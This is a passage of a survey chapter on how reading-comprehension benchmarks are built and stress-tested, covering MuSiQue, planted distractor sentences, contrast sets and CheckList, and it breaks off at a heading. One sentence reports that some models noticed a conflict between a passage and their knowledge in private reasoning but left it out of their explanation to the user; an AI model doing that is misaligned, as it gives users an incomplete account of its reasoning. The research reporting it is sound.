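The repairs so far start with questions that crowdworkers had already written. Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue by joining single-step questions. For example, they joined "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

The researchers explain their goal with a calculation. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p if it has the earlier answers, and gets the last step right with probability r without them. A model that works through all k steps succeeds with probability at most p^k, while one that skips to the end succeeds with probability r, however many steps there are. If p is 0.9, the chance of getting through four steps is at most about 0.66, so a model with r = 0.7 would do better by skipping. To prevent this,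 r must be smaller than p^k in the dataset.

To keep r low, they set two conditions for a pair of questions q1 and q2, where a1 and a2 are the answers, C is the text and M is a trained model:

M(q1, no text) ≠ a1

M(q2 with a1 hidden, C) ≠ a2

The first condition requires that the model can't answer the opening question from memory. The second requires that it can't answer the last question without the answer to the previous one. In the Namibia example, the model sees "Who succeeded ___?", and the pair should pass only if the model can't identify Pohamba from the text.

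The construction went as follows:

1. The researchers collected single-step questions from five datasets based on Wikipedia, including SQuAD. They dropped any that none of five strong models could answer even partly, since these were probably errors.
2. They paired questions when the answer to one was a name that appeared in the other, and checked that both referred to the same thing.
3. They applied the two conditions, using Longformer, a fine-tuned model built for long texts. This kept 74.5% of the opening questions but only 26.5% of the later ones.
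4. They joined the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four steps.
5. They divided the questions so that no training question shared a single-step question, an answer to any step or a gold paragraph with a test question.
6. They gave each question 20 paragraphs, taking the distractors from paragraphs that had served as gold paragraphs for other single-step questions. The search for distractors left out the intermediate answers.
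7. Crowdworkers wrote each set of steps as one natural question.

The crowdworkers had a much smaller role here than in HotpotQA. They no longer decided what a question should require, and the researchers chose only 17 of the 100 who took part in a trial. The researchers paid them 25 to 60 cents a question, or about $15 an hour, and ended up with 24,814 questions.

The next table compares MuSiQue with HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a multi-hop dataset built from hand-written rules. The researchers trained the models on about 20,000 questions from each dataset, and the same group of crowdworkers provided the human scores.

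| F1 | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads only one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Score possible without connecting facts | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

Trivedi and colleagues then removed the safeguards one at a time. Without the two conditions, the single-paragraph model scored 59.2 on MuSiQue. With an ordinary random split between training and test questions, it scored 85.1, and a model not given the question scored 69.5. Much of the benefit therefore came from preventing models from reusing answers they had seen in training. The choice of distractors also mattered. A model not given the question identified the gold paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4 when the distractors came from all of Wikipedia, but 0 when they were gold paragraphs for other questions.

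The best model scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, 28 points behind people. It worked through the steps one by one and scored 57.9 on development questions with two steps, 47.9 with three and 28.1 with four. These scores fall as p^k does, where p is the chance of getting each step right and k is the number of steps. Another model, which answered in a single pass, scored around 42 whatever the number of steps. One would expect this from a model that often skips to the last step, though the researchers don't draw this conclusion.

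MuSiQue also has weaknesses. Its filter removed questions that one kind of model could answer by a shortcut, but other models may find different shortcuts. When Trivedi and colleagues applied the filter again with models trained on the finished dataset, about a fifth of the later steps no longer passed. A filter that keeps questions because a model fails them can also keep ambiguous or badly worded questions, which may be part of the reason people scored 6.5 points lower on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA. Hardly anybody would ask some of the longer questions, such as one about the year Napoleon occupied the city where the mother of the woman who introduced the Louis XVI style at court died.

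*MuSiQue* also has a harder version that pairs each question with a copy missing one necessary fact, and a model must judge both correctly to score. The single-paragraph model scored 2.3 on this version. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) calls *MuSiQue* the hardest widely used multi-hop benchmark with a fixed collection of texts as of early 2026.

### False chains of reasoning

These repairs were designed for fine-tuned models. In tests by Bhuiya and colleagues, fake paragraphs like Jiang and Bansal's had almost no effect on LLMs. Across 2,000 questions, Llama-2-70B had an F1 of 53.9 without the fakes and 54.6 with them, and the scores of two other open models from 2023 also barely changed. Bhuiya and colleagues suggest that the fakes are too isolated. Nothing else in the text mentions Valencia Street Circuit Limited, for instance, so following links between paragraphs would not lead a model to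 it.

They therefore wrote complete false chains of reasoning. One HotpotQA question is how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. One gold paragraph names the arena as the Androscoggin Bank Colisée, and the other gives its capacity as 3,677. The method replaces "home" with "playoff" in the first step, and GPT-4 then writes two paragraphs to fit the changed question. In the first, the team played its playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the second gives that arena's capacity as 4,500.

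Both chains lead from the team to an arena to a number, and both numbers are of the right type. The false chain also shares most of the question's words. Only "home" distinguishes the two, so the model has to check that detail before it takes the second step.

| Model | Fake paragraphs | F1 without them | F1 with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 78.5 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2 | 87.1 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 91.1 | 77.0 |

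GPT-3.5's score fell by 45%, the largest relative drop. GPT-4's fell much less, but Bhuiya and colleagues tested it on only 250 questions because of the cost. They also tried more elaborate prompts on two Llama models, but these made little difference.

The fake paragraphs affected the fine-tuned model and the LLMs differently. A Longformer trained on HotpotQA lost more performance when all the fake paragraphs imitated the second step, which contains the answer, than when some also imitated the first. The LLMs showed the opposite pattern, so they seem to have been more vulnerable to a false route than to extra paragraphs that resembled the right one. GPT-3.5 is a partial exception, as it did slightly worse when the fake paragraphs did not form a linked chain.

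Bhuiya and colleagues report that people had no difficulty with the false chains, but their evidence is thin. Five people answered 49 multiple-choice questions, seeing only the relevant sentences instead of ten full paragraphs. They averaged 70.6% correct. Pooling their votes gave 84.6%, and at least one person was right on 95.9% of the questions. Nobody answered the same questions without the false chains, so the study can't show how much the false chains lowered people's scores. Participants said informally that finding the answer was "a bit tricky" at times. The results do show that most of the questions could still be answered, which was the main thing the study set out to check.

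### When the model already knows the answer

MuSiQue's first condition was that a model should not be able to answer the opening question without text. This protection has weakened as models have learned more, because questions that passed with a Longformer in 2021 can fail with a newer LLM. Without any text, GPT-5 gets an F1 of 37.6 on MuSiQue, already higher than the 32.0 of the fine-tuned model that read one paragraph.

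Researchers often tell models to ignore what they know, but this doesn't remove the knowledge, and a correct answer doesn't show whether the model used it. The standard prompt in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026), for example, tells models to deduce the answer solely from the 18 documents supplied. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in LLMs, describes direct associations between a question and its answer as factual shortcuts, and reports that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed such shortcuts.

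One way to stop a model from answering from memory is to invent the facts. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) used an LLM to replace the answer to every step in MuSiQue's chains with a made-up name and rewrite the gold paragraphs to match. The LLM then added false chains, one branching off at each step, with names of the same type as those in the true chain. Without the text, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 of 1.74 out of 100, so it could not rely on memory.

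Yun and colleagues tested ten models, the newest of them from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.66 on MuSiQue and 48.96 on the new questions, and GPT-4o fell from 63.69 to 48.52. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they also measured the two changes separately:

| What Gemini 2.5 Pro received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Original gold paragraphs only | 73.99 |
| Gold paragraphs with invented facts | 62.02 |
| Invented facts and false chains | 57.33 |

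The false chains lowered scores by 4.7 points and the invented facts by 12. Two years earlier, four fake paragraphs had lowered GPT-4's score by 14.1 points. This suggests that the weakness is shrinking, although the questions and the fakes were different. In their main comparison, Yun and colleagues report only 53.89 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full test, and they don't explain the difference from 57.33.

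Yun and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the difficulty of setting aside memorised facts. But the original score may also have been too high, because a model that has memorised who succeeded Sam Nujoma doesn't need to read about it. Or the LLM may have made mistakes when it rewrote the paragraphs, leaving some questions without a clear answer. A human score would help to distinguish this last explanation from the others, but they didn't collect one. The model's 73.99 also can't be compared directly with the 78.0 that people scored on MuSiQue, because people had to find the facts among 20 paragraphs and the model received only the paragraphs it needed.

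*Omanic* (2026) returns to checking each step, now for LLMs. Its 967 four-step questions took more than 300 hours of annotation and expert review, and each comes with its four single-step questions and their answers. Researchers can therefore see which step a model gets wrong, which a final score does not show. However, step-by-step scoring alone cannot separate reading from recall, because a model can also remember the intermediate answers. Using invented facts avoids this problem, but Yun and colleagues did not test any model released in 2026, so their results do not show how much of the weakness remains in the newest models.

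## What happens when the passage is altered?

Researchers can test how a model reads by editing the passage and checking whether its answer changes as a careful reader's would. They choose edits whose effect on a reader is easy to predict. If a passage gives one quarterback's age and someone adds a sentence about another quarterback, the answer to a question about the first quarterback should stay the same. If someone swaps the dates of two battles, the answer to "Which came first?" should change.

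Ray Choudhury and colleagues' definition of human-level competence requires a system to do the task correctly and to rely mostly on information that a competent reader would also find relevant. The system must keep doing both when the text changes in ways that don't trouble competent people.

### A misleading last sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tried this on SQuAD. One passage is about quarterbacks in the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. It mentions that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at 38, and the question asks which quarterback was 38 in that game. A combination of several BiDAF models answered correctly. After Jia and Liang added one sentence to the end of the passage, the system answered "Jeff Dean". They made such sentences in four steps:

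1. A program changes the question, so that a sentence built from it won't answer the original. It replaces ordinary nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. In this case, 38 became 37 and Super Bowl XXXIII became Champ Bowl XXXIV.
2. The program takes a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a list that the researchers wrote, with one entry for each of 26 types. The entry for a person was Jeff Dean.
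3. About 50 hand-written rules turn the changed question and the fake answer into a statement. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." The Super Bowl question would give something like "The quarterback Jeff Dean was 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the statement's English, and three others reject any version that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer. The finished sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The jersey number was probably a worker's idea, since the question doesn't mention one.

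This process gives up to five approved sentences per question. In the main test, the program tries each one on a model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. In a milder version, it adds one at random. Jia and Liang ran both tests on 1,000 development questions with sixteen published models, twelve of which they had not used while developing the method. They also gave each question to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer.

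| F1 | Sixteen models, average | People |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| One approved sentence at random | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| The worst of up to five sentences | 36.4 | 79.5 |

Every model lost more than 27 points in the worst case. People lost 13, but the procedure exaggerates their difficulty because it counts only the worst of several answers. If each group of three workers makes a careless mistake on 4% of questions, the chance that at least one of five groups gets a question wrong is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%, even if the added sentences mislead nobody. The random sentence is a fairer comparison, and there people lost 3.4 points while the models lost 28.8 on average.

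Models and people also differed in where their wrong answers came from. Across the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the wrong answers caused by the added sentence were taken from that sentence, compared with 27.3% for people.

Jia and Liang also used a program to build a ten-word string by trial and error, ignoring grammar and keeping the words that most reduced a model's chance of answering correctly. The average F1 of the four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7. This attack requires the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, and it takes too many attempts to test on people.

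### Overstability

Researchers already knew that image-recognition systems could be oversensitive, changing their answers when someone added noise too faint for people to see. Jia and Liang found the opposite fault in reading models and called it overstability. An overstable model treats two sentences as equivalent even when a small difference in wording gives them different meanings.

In another example, the question is which city Tesla moved to in 1880, and the passage shows that it was Prague. The program adds a sentence saying that Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881. A model that now answers "Chicago" has ignored the change of person and year because the rest of the sentence fits the question.

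Jia and Liang compared the questions that the combined BiDAF system still answered correctly with those on which it was misled. In the first group, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% in the second. The system also did better on short questions. Changing one word of a long question leaves many others unchanged, so the misleading sentence still looks like a good match. One would expect both patterns from a system that chooses the sentence sharing the most words with the question.

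### Is the test fair?

One objection is that the added sentences are artificial, since a Wikipedia editor would not end a paragraph about John Elway with a remark on Champ Bowl XXXIV. Jia and Liang checked 100 of the sentences that had misled the combined BiDAF system. They found seven small grammatical errors and one sentence that could be read as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". The other sentences were odd but understandable.

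Tests with artificial sentences may still be a poor guide to how a model handles ordinary text. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced SQuAD passages with later versions of the same paragraphs from Wikipedia's edit history. Sixteen fine-tuned models, from BERT's generation or later, lost at most 3.1% of their F1. But editors who fix grammar or add detail rarely write a near copy of a question with a different name in it, so a system that only matches words could also cope with most real edits. Planted sentences are useful because they help distinguish word matching from reading, which ordinary text seldom does.

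Training a model on misleading sentences can raise its score, but in one experiment most of the gain disappeared when the sentences changed. Jia and Liang generated a misleading sentence for every SQuAD training question, without the crowdworkers' corrections, and retrained BiDAF on the old and new data together. Its F1 on the worst-case test rose from 34.8 to 70.4, close to the 75.1 it now scored on ordinary passages. They then moved the added sentence from the end of the passage to the beginning and changed the fake answers, for example from Jeff Dean to Charles Babbage. The retrained model scored 39.2 on this test, compared with 34.3 for a model trained only on the original data. The training seems to have taught BiDAF to ignore the last sentence and reject a short list of fake answers.

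### Edits that change the right answer

A contrast set makes small edits to a passage or question that change the right answer, unlike a planted sentence, which leaves it the same. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made such sets for ten datasets, five of them about reading comprehension. The edits were made by researchers who knew each dataset well, in most cases its creators, because Gardner and colleagues thought crowdworkers would struggle to understand what a dataset was meant to test. The researchers also avoided checking their edits against a model as they worked, so that the sets would not reflect one model's particular weaknesses. They spent about 144 hours producing 3,606 edited items for the five reading datasets.

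According to one passage, Deion Sanders, who played both baseball and American football, took part in the 1992 World Series. The original question is whether he ever won a World Series, and the answer is no. The edited question is whether he ever played in one, and the answer is yes. In other sets, the editors changed "shortest" to "longest", swapped the dates of two events, or made a hormone stop plants from growing instead of helping them grow.

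Gardner and colleagues tested fine-tuned models that were among the best available for each dataset. They reported each model's score on the edited items and its consistency, which is the share of sets in which it gets the original and all the edited versions right. A model that answers "yes" to both Sanders questions gets one right but has a consistency of zero.

| Dataset | What it tests | Edited items | Score on original test | Score on edited items | Consistency |
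|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | 947 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Whom or what a word refers to | 700 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying causes and effects to a new case | 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 339 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | How long or how often things happen | 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The edited items might simply be harder. To find out, team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 items before and after editing, for two of these datasets. Their score fell from 76.0 to 73.0 on ROPES and from 95.2 to 88.4 on Quoref. The Quoref edits therefore probably made the questions harder, but the model's score fell by 15.1 points, more than twice as much.

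Gardner and colleagues did not measure human performance on DROP's edited items, and 38% of a sample of those edits added a reasoning step, which may have made the questions harder. But the model did best on those edits, with an F1 of 67.5, compared with 53.2 when the edit reversed part of the question's meaning and 47.3 when it changed the order of events. DROP's crowdworkers had tended to ask about events in the order the passage told them, so a model could often answer from position alone. Changing the order removed that shortcut.

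Crowdworkers can make edits of this kind too. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid them 65 cents to revise a text just enough that a different label applied. More than 500 workers contributed to the final sets of counterfactually revised data, which cover 2,440 film reviews and several thousand sentence pairs from SNLI, the inference dataset in which the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. For each sentence pair, some workers rewrote the premise and others the hypothesis.

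BERT, fine-tuned on about 500,000 original SNLI pairs, labelled 90.4% of the original test pairs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 74.3% when workers had rewritten the hypothesis and to 54.3% when they had rewritten the premise. A model that saw only hypotheses fell from 69.0% to 15.4%, far below chance, on the pairs with new premises. These pairs had the same hypotheses but different labels, so the patterns the model had learned now produced wrong answers. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell only from 93.2% to 88.3%, but simpler models did much worse.

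Training on revised data made BERT more accurate on revised examples. When Kaushik and colleagues fine-tuned it on 8,300 sentence pairs, most of them revised, it got 64.6% of the pairs with new premises right, compared with 44.6% after training on the same number of original pairs. Its accuracy on the original test fell from 77.8% to 73.5%. Because the workers who revised the training and test data followed the same instructions, BERT may have learned some of their editing habits, as BiDAF did with the misleading sentences. The film reviews give some evidence against that. When Kaushik and colleagues replaced half of the training reviews with revised versions, BERT's accuracy on unedited Amazon product reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

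### Why passing proves less than failing

If people can still answer an edited item and a model can't, the model was not using the text as they do, at least on that item. A correct answer is weaker evidence, because it rules out only the shortcuts that the edit would have exposed. For example, moving the planted sentence to the beginning and changing the fake names showed that the retrained BiDAF had not learned to tell relevant sentences from irrelevant ones, even though it had scored 70.4 before these changes.

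Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". They can reveal that a model's judgments differ from the correct ones near a given item, but success on a few variations of that item cannot confirm that the model would handle the rest correctly, because nobody can write out every possible one. Success on the original test sets cannot confirm this either.

An unchanged average is even weaker evidence. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after an edit that should make no difference, it may have given the same answers each time, or it may have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. In the second case, irrelevant changes would have decided a fifth of its results. Wu and colleagues documented such gains in 85 cases where a Wikipedia edit turned wrong answers into right ones for at least two models. *The Illusion of Robustness*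 (2026) reports that overall accuracy also hides flipped answers in tests with irrelevant text.

A model's failure on an altered passage is also weaker evidence if the edit is poor. If an edit leaves a question with no right answer, or with two, even careful readers will lose points on it. Results without human scores on the altered questions are therefore harder to interpret.

### Large language models and misleading text

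The models that Jia and Liang tested are now nine years old. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on reasoning models from 2025, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They used eleven datasets, including MuSiQue, and added either a random document or a distractor that an LLM had written for the question.

| Score on MuSiQue | No distractor | Random document | Distractor written for the question |
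|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0 | 73.7 | 45.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score without distractors and the lowest with distractors written for the question, a drop of almost 50 points. The false reasoning chains that Yun and colleagues added to questions from the same dataset lowered its score by only 4.7 points, so the kind of distractor must matter a great deal. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that might help a model find the answer, but a distractor can also be unfair to the model if it states a wrong answer so plainly that a reader has no grounds for preferring the right one. A human score on the same items, like the 89.2 in Jia and Liang's study, would show how much of the drop is due to the model.

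The length of the text also matters. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, questions from the Natural Questions dataset and varied how many of the surrounding distractors were hard. In a text of about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), accuracy fell from 89.0% with no hard distractors to 82.5% when all of them were hard. In a text of 128,000 tokens, it fell from 87.0% to 62.0%. More than half of that loss came from making the first tenth of the distractors hard.

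Real edits have a smaller effect on LLMs. Wu and colleagues selected 234 SQuAD questions on which Wikipedia edits had caused older models to fail. GPT-4o's score on these questions fell from 93.2 to 85.9 after the edits. This loss is modest for a set chosen to be difficult, and faulty items could account for much of it. When people checked 210 similar failures from SQuAD 2.0, they judged that a correct answer could still be found for only 86%.

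Thirteen open LLMs lost an average of 4.7% of their score on HotpotQA and 22.2% on DROP when the passages were edited. Faulty questions may explain some of this loss. The program kept a question if its reference answer still appeared somewhere in the edited passage, which doesn't guarantee that the answer is still correct. DROP includes arithmetic questions, so changing one number in a passage can change the correct answer.

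### When the passage contradicts what the model knows

Edits can also make a passage contradict what a model has memorized. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a passage stating that the capital of France is London, followed by a question about the capital. On a reading test, the right answer is London, because the question is about the passage. A model that answers Paris has relied on its memory. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models often answered from memory in this way.

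A model can reject a passage that contradicts no known fact. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes how Mistral-7B, a small model, read that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China. Asked who lives in Russia, it replied that neither did, explaining that Li Wei is a Chinese name.

The newest models usually go along with a passage's false claim if it is plausible. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath et al., 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. It used 86 questions on psychology, economics and health that all five could answer without help, and an LLM wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting a wrong option for each. The study also used two existing sets of false passages. The models chose the passage's answer in most cases on every set except FaithEval, whose claims are more obviously false. Only about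 a third of the responses pointed out the conflict. Gemini and the two open models often noted it in their private reasoning but left it out of their explanation to the user.

These results show that the models can take an answer from a passage even when it contradicts what they learned in training, which a model relying only on memory could not do. Failures to give the passage's answer are harder to interpret, because the right response depends on the purpose. Someone testing reading comprehension wants the passage's answer, while someone asking for health advice wants to be told that the passage is wrong. A reading test would mark a model wrong for keeping its original answer, even if its explanation of the conflict showed that it had used the passage.

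Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) removed some of this ambiguity in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* They asked nine open models to turn lists of facts into sentences without changing the facts, a task with only one correct response. Some lists were true and others had names and dates swapped at random. On a 1-to-5 scale of faithfulness to the list, sentences from the false lists scored only 0.05 points lower than those from the true ones. Telling the models to treat the lists as authoritative made almost no difference.

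Occasionally a model corrected the data. One list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, but Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true year. Another LLM, Kimi K3, marked the sentences, and its marks agreed well with human marks. When DeepSeek V4 Pro marked the same sentences, the gap between true and false lists was more than three times as large. DeepSeek's marks agreed less well with the human ones, so the choice of marker probably explains much of the larger gap.

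## What do behavioural tests find in models that match the human score?

Answering questions about an altered passage still takes many skills, so when a model fails, the cause is often unclear. A behavioural test checks one skill at a time. The tester writes many simple items that anyone with the skill should get right, gives them to the model and counts the wrong answers. The idea comes from software engineering, where testers check a program's output for each input without looking at its code.

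In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, the best-known method of this kind, and tried it on three tasks where benchmarks suggested that models were as accurate as people. For reading comprehension, they tested BERT-large fine-tuned on SQuAD, which had an F1 of 93.2, two points above the recorded human score.

### A grid of abilities and tests

A tester using CheckList fills in a grid in which each row is an ability and each column is a type of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten rows: vocabulary, categories and opposites, robustness to typing errors and irrelevant changes, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (who or what a word such as "he" refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. Testers can add rows for their own task.

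The columns are three types of test:

- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of short items with known answers. For example, if the passage is "Mary is smarter than John" and the question is "Who is the smartest kid?", the answer should be Mary.
- An **invariance test** changes an item in a way that should not affect the answer, such as swapping two letters in the question, and counts how often the model's answer changes.
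- A **directional expectation test** changes an item so that the answer should move in a known direction. If someone adds "You are lame." to a message to an airline, a program that rates the message's mood should not rate it as more positive.

Invariance and directional tests don't need reference answers, because the tester only compares the model's outputs before and after changing the input. The tester can therefore use any text, but a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice.

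### From a template to a failure rate

CheckList produces most of its items from templates, which are sentences with blanks that a program fills from word lists. A test of negation in the passage could go as follows:

1. The tester writes one item. The passage is "Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is." and the question is "Who is a writer?"
2. The tester replaces the names and the profession with blanks. The passage becomes "{P1} is not a {PROF}, {P2} is" and the question "Who is a {PROF}?" The right answer is whichever name fills {P2}.
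3. The program fills the blanks with every combination of words from its lists. With 50 names and 10 professions, one template gives 50 × 49 × 10 = 24,500 items, and the tester might draw 400 of them at random.
4. The model answers the 400 questions, and the program compares each answer with the name in {P2}.
5. The failure rate is the share of items the model gets wrong.

BERT failed 67.5% of the tests of negation in the passage. Each passage contains two names, so choosing one at random would fail only about half the time.

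Ribeiro and colleagues released their software with lists of names, cities and nationalities to fill blanks in test sentences. For other blanks, it uses suggestions from a language model. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa's suggestions include "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which the tester sorts into positive and negative. Ribeiro and colleagues also released their full set of SQuAD tests, so anyone can run them on another model.

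### What BERT got wrong

The table shows a selection of the reading tests, with an example of a wrong answer for each.

| Ability | Passage and question | BERT's answer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Jeremy is more optimistic than Taylor. Who is more pessimistic? | Jeremy | 100% |
| Comparison | Victoria is younger than Dylan. Who is less young? | Victoria | 20.0% |
| Categories | There is a tiny purple box in the room. What size is the box? | purple | 82.4% |
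| Job or nationality | Stephanie is an Indian accountant. What is Stephanie's job? | Indian accountant | 49.4% |
| Before and after | Logan became a farmer before Danielle did. Who became a farmer last? | Logan | 82.9% |
| Negation in the passage | Aaron is not a writer. Rebecca is. Who is a writer? | Aaron | 67.5% |
| Negation in the question | Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor? | Mark | 100% |
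| He and she | Melissa and Antonio are friends. He is a journalist and she an adviser. Who is a journalist? | Melissa | 100% |
| Who did what to whom | Richard bothers Elizabeth. Who is bothered? | Richard | 60.8% |
| The same, with three people | Jose hates Lisa. Kevin is hated by Lisa. Who hates Kevin? | Jose | 95.7% |

BERT did much better on invariance tests. Swapping two neighbouring letters in the question changed its answer in 11.6% of cases, and adding an irrelevant sentence to the passage changed it in 9.8%. Changing "duty" to "udty" in a question about the ideal duty of Newcomen's steam engine changed BERT's answer from 7 million to 5 million.

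Some failures are worse than others. The response "Indian accountant" contains the right answer and would score 67 out of 100 on SQuAD's F1 metric, but answering "Mark" to "Who is not an actor?" is entirely wrong.

The 100% failure rates have more than one possible explanation. If the right name came first in half of the items, a model that always chose the first name would fail only half of them. BERT may have been wrong in a very regular way. Alternatively, each test case may have grouped several versions of a question and counted as a failure if BERT got any version wrong. Under either explanation, BERT wasn't using the pronoun reliably, but under the second it may have answered many of the individual questions correctly.

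Ribeiro and colleagues also ran the negation test with particular professions and with one man and one woman in each passage. BERT wrongly named the man as the doctor in 89.1% of cases where only the woman was one, and wrongly named the woman in 3.2% of cases where only the man was. With "secretary", the bias was reversed, and BERT wrongly named the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%.

The separate failure rates for the two arrangements show that BERT mostly answered the doctor items by following a stereotype about who is a doctor, and that the word "not" had little effect on its answers. A combined rate would hide this pattern. With equal numbers of both arrangements, it would be about 46%, which looks like guessing.

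### Other tasks and other testers

The other two tasks were sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative) and spotting duplicate questions. Commercial sentiment programs from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed more than 90% of the time on sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." BERT failed on 84.8% of them and RoBERTa on 7.2%. BERT and RoBERTa had beaten the recorded human accuracy on duplicate questions, but about 78% of the time both treated asking whether someone is a photographer as the same question as asking whether they are an accredited photographer.

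Models with nearly the same benchmark score can fail very different tests. BERT and RoBERTa scored 91.1% and 91.3% on the duplicate-question benchmark. But when, for example, one question asked about someone's life before becoming an agent and the other asked about their life afterward, BERT labelled the two as duplicates every time and RoBERTa never did.

To find out whether other people could use the method, Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to look for faults in a BERT model trained on duplicate questions. They split them into three equal groups:

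| What the group received | Tests written per person | Items per test | Serious faults found per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| The list of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| The list and the template tool | 13.5 | 198.0 | 6.2 |

The list of abilities seems to have made most of the difference, since templates multiplied the number of items but raised the number of serious faults found by less than one per person. With six people in each group, that increase could be due to chance. The participants rated the faults' seriousness themselves, but another person's later ratings gave nearly identical totals.

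In a separate five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's sentiment program came up with about 30 tests and found many faults they hadn't known about, even though customers were already using the program.

### How a model can score 93 and fail

A model can lack a skill and lose few points on a benchmark if that skill rarely decides the answer. If 2% of questions depended entirely on whether "he" means one man or another, a model that got all of these wrong and everything else right would still score 98. Negation matters even less on SQuAD. When Sugawara and colleagues deleted words such as "not", "every" and "if" from its test items, BERT's F1 fell by only half a point.

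*Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on language models, reports that benchmarks contain less negation than ordinary text and that the negations they do contain often don't affect the answer. But rarity can't fully explain how models that handle negation poorly still score well. In the film-review benchmark that Ribeiro and colleagues used to train their sentiment models, 18% of the test sentences contain a negation. BERT got 91.5% of these right and RoBERTa 93.9%, yet both failed simple negation tests.

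Benchmark items also mix the skill being tested with easier cues. A real review that includes "not" usually has other words that reveal the writer's opinion. In SQuAD, a passage may mention several people, but the answer is usually in the sentence that shares the most words with the question. CheckList's items remove these cues. Aaron and Rebecca are both names, and both appear within a few words of "writer", so a model can't choose between them by matching types and words.

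### Objections to the tests

Ribeiro and colleagues write that their sentiment table shows a subset of tests with high failure rates, and they call the tables for the other two tasks selections. The average of the published rates therefore doesn't measure how often a model goes wrong in general. But a model that fails 82.9% of simple questions about "before" and "after" still has a problem with those questions, however many other tests it passes.

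A stronger objection is that the items don't resemble normal text. SQuAD excludes paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, and the passage about Aaron and Rebecca has about 35. BERT had trained on encyclopedia paragraphs, so it may have failed partly because the format was new to it. Some of the wording is also odd, since few people would ask who is "less young". But BERT failed only 20.0% of those items, and only 26.2% of a set with questions such as who bought an animal when one person bought a hamster and another a truck. An unfamiliar format would not produce such different results on equally short passages, so much of the difference must come from the skills being tested.

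The table of reading results has no human scores. People would presumably do very well on most of these items, but simple sentences can be hard to judge. Crowdworkers averaged only 76% on HANS, the set of sentence pairs in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words.

A developer could also train a model on items from the same templates until it passed. The gains might only partly carry over to other kinds of sentence, as BERT's did on HANS. The problem is greater for public tests such as CheckList's, available since 2020, because later models may have been trained on them.

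As with contrast sets, passing a test doesn't show that a model has the skill. Commercial sentiment programs passed a simple fairness check by rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the programs were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test. *AutoTestForge* (2025), which proposes an automated alternative to CheckList, notes that good templates are hard to design and that tests of single skills can miss problems that appear when a text requires several at once.

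### Invariance tests on large language models

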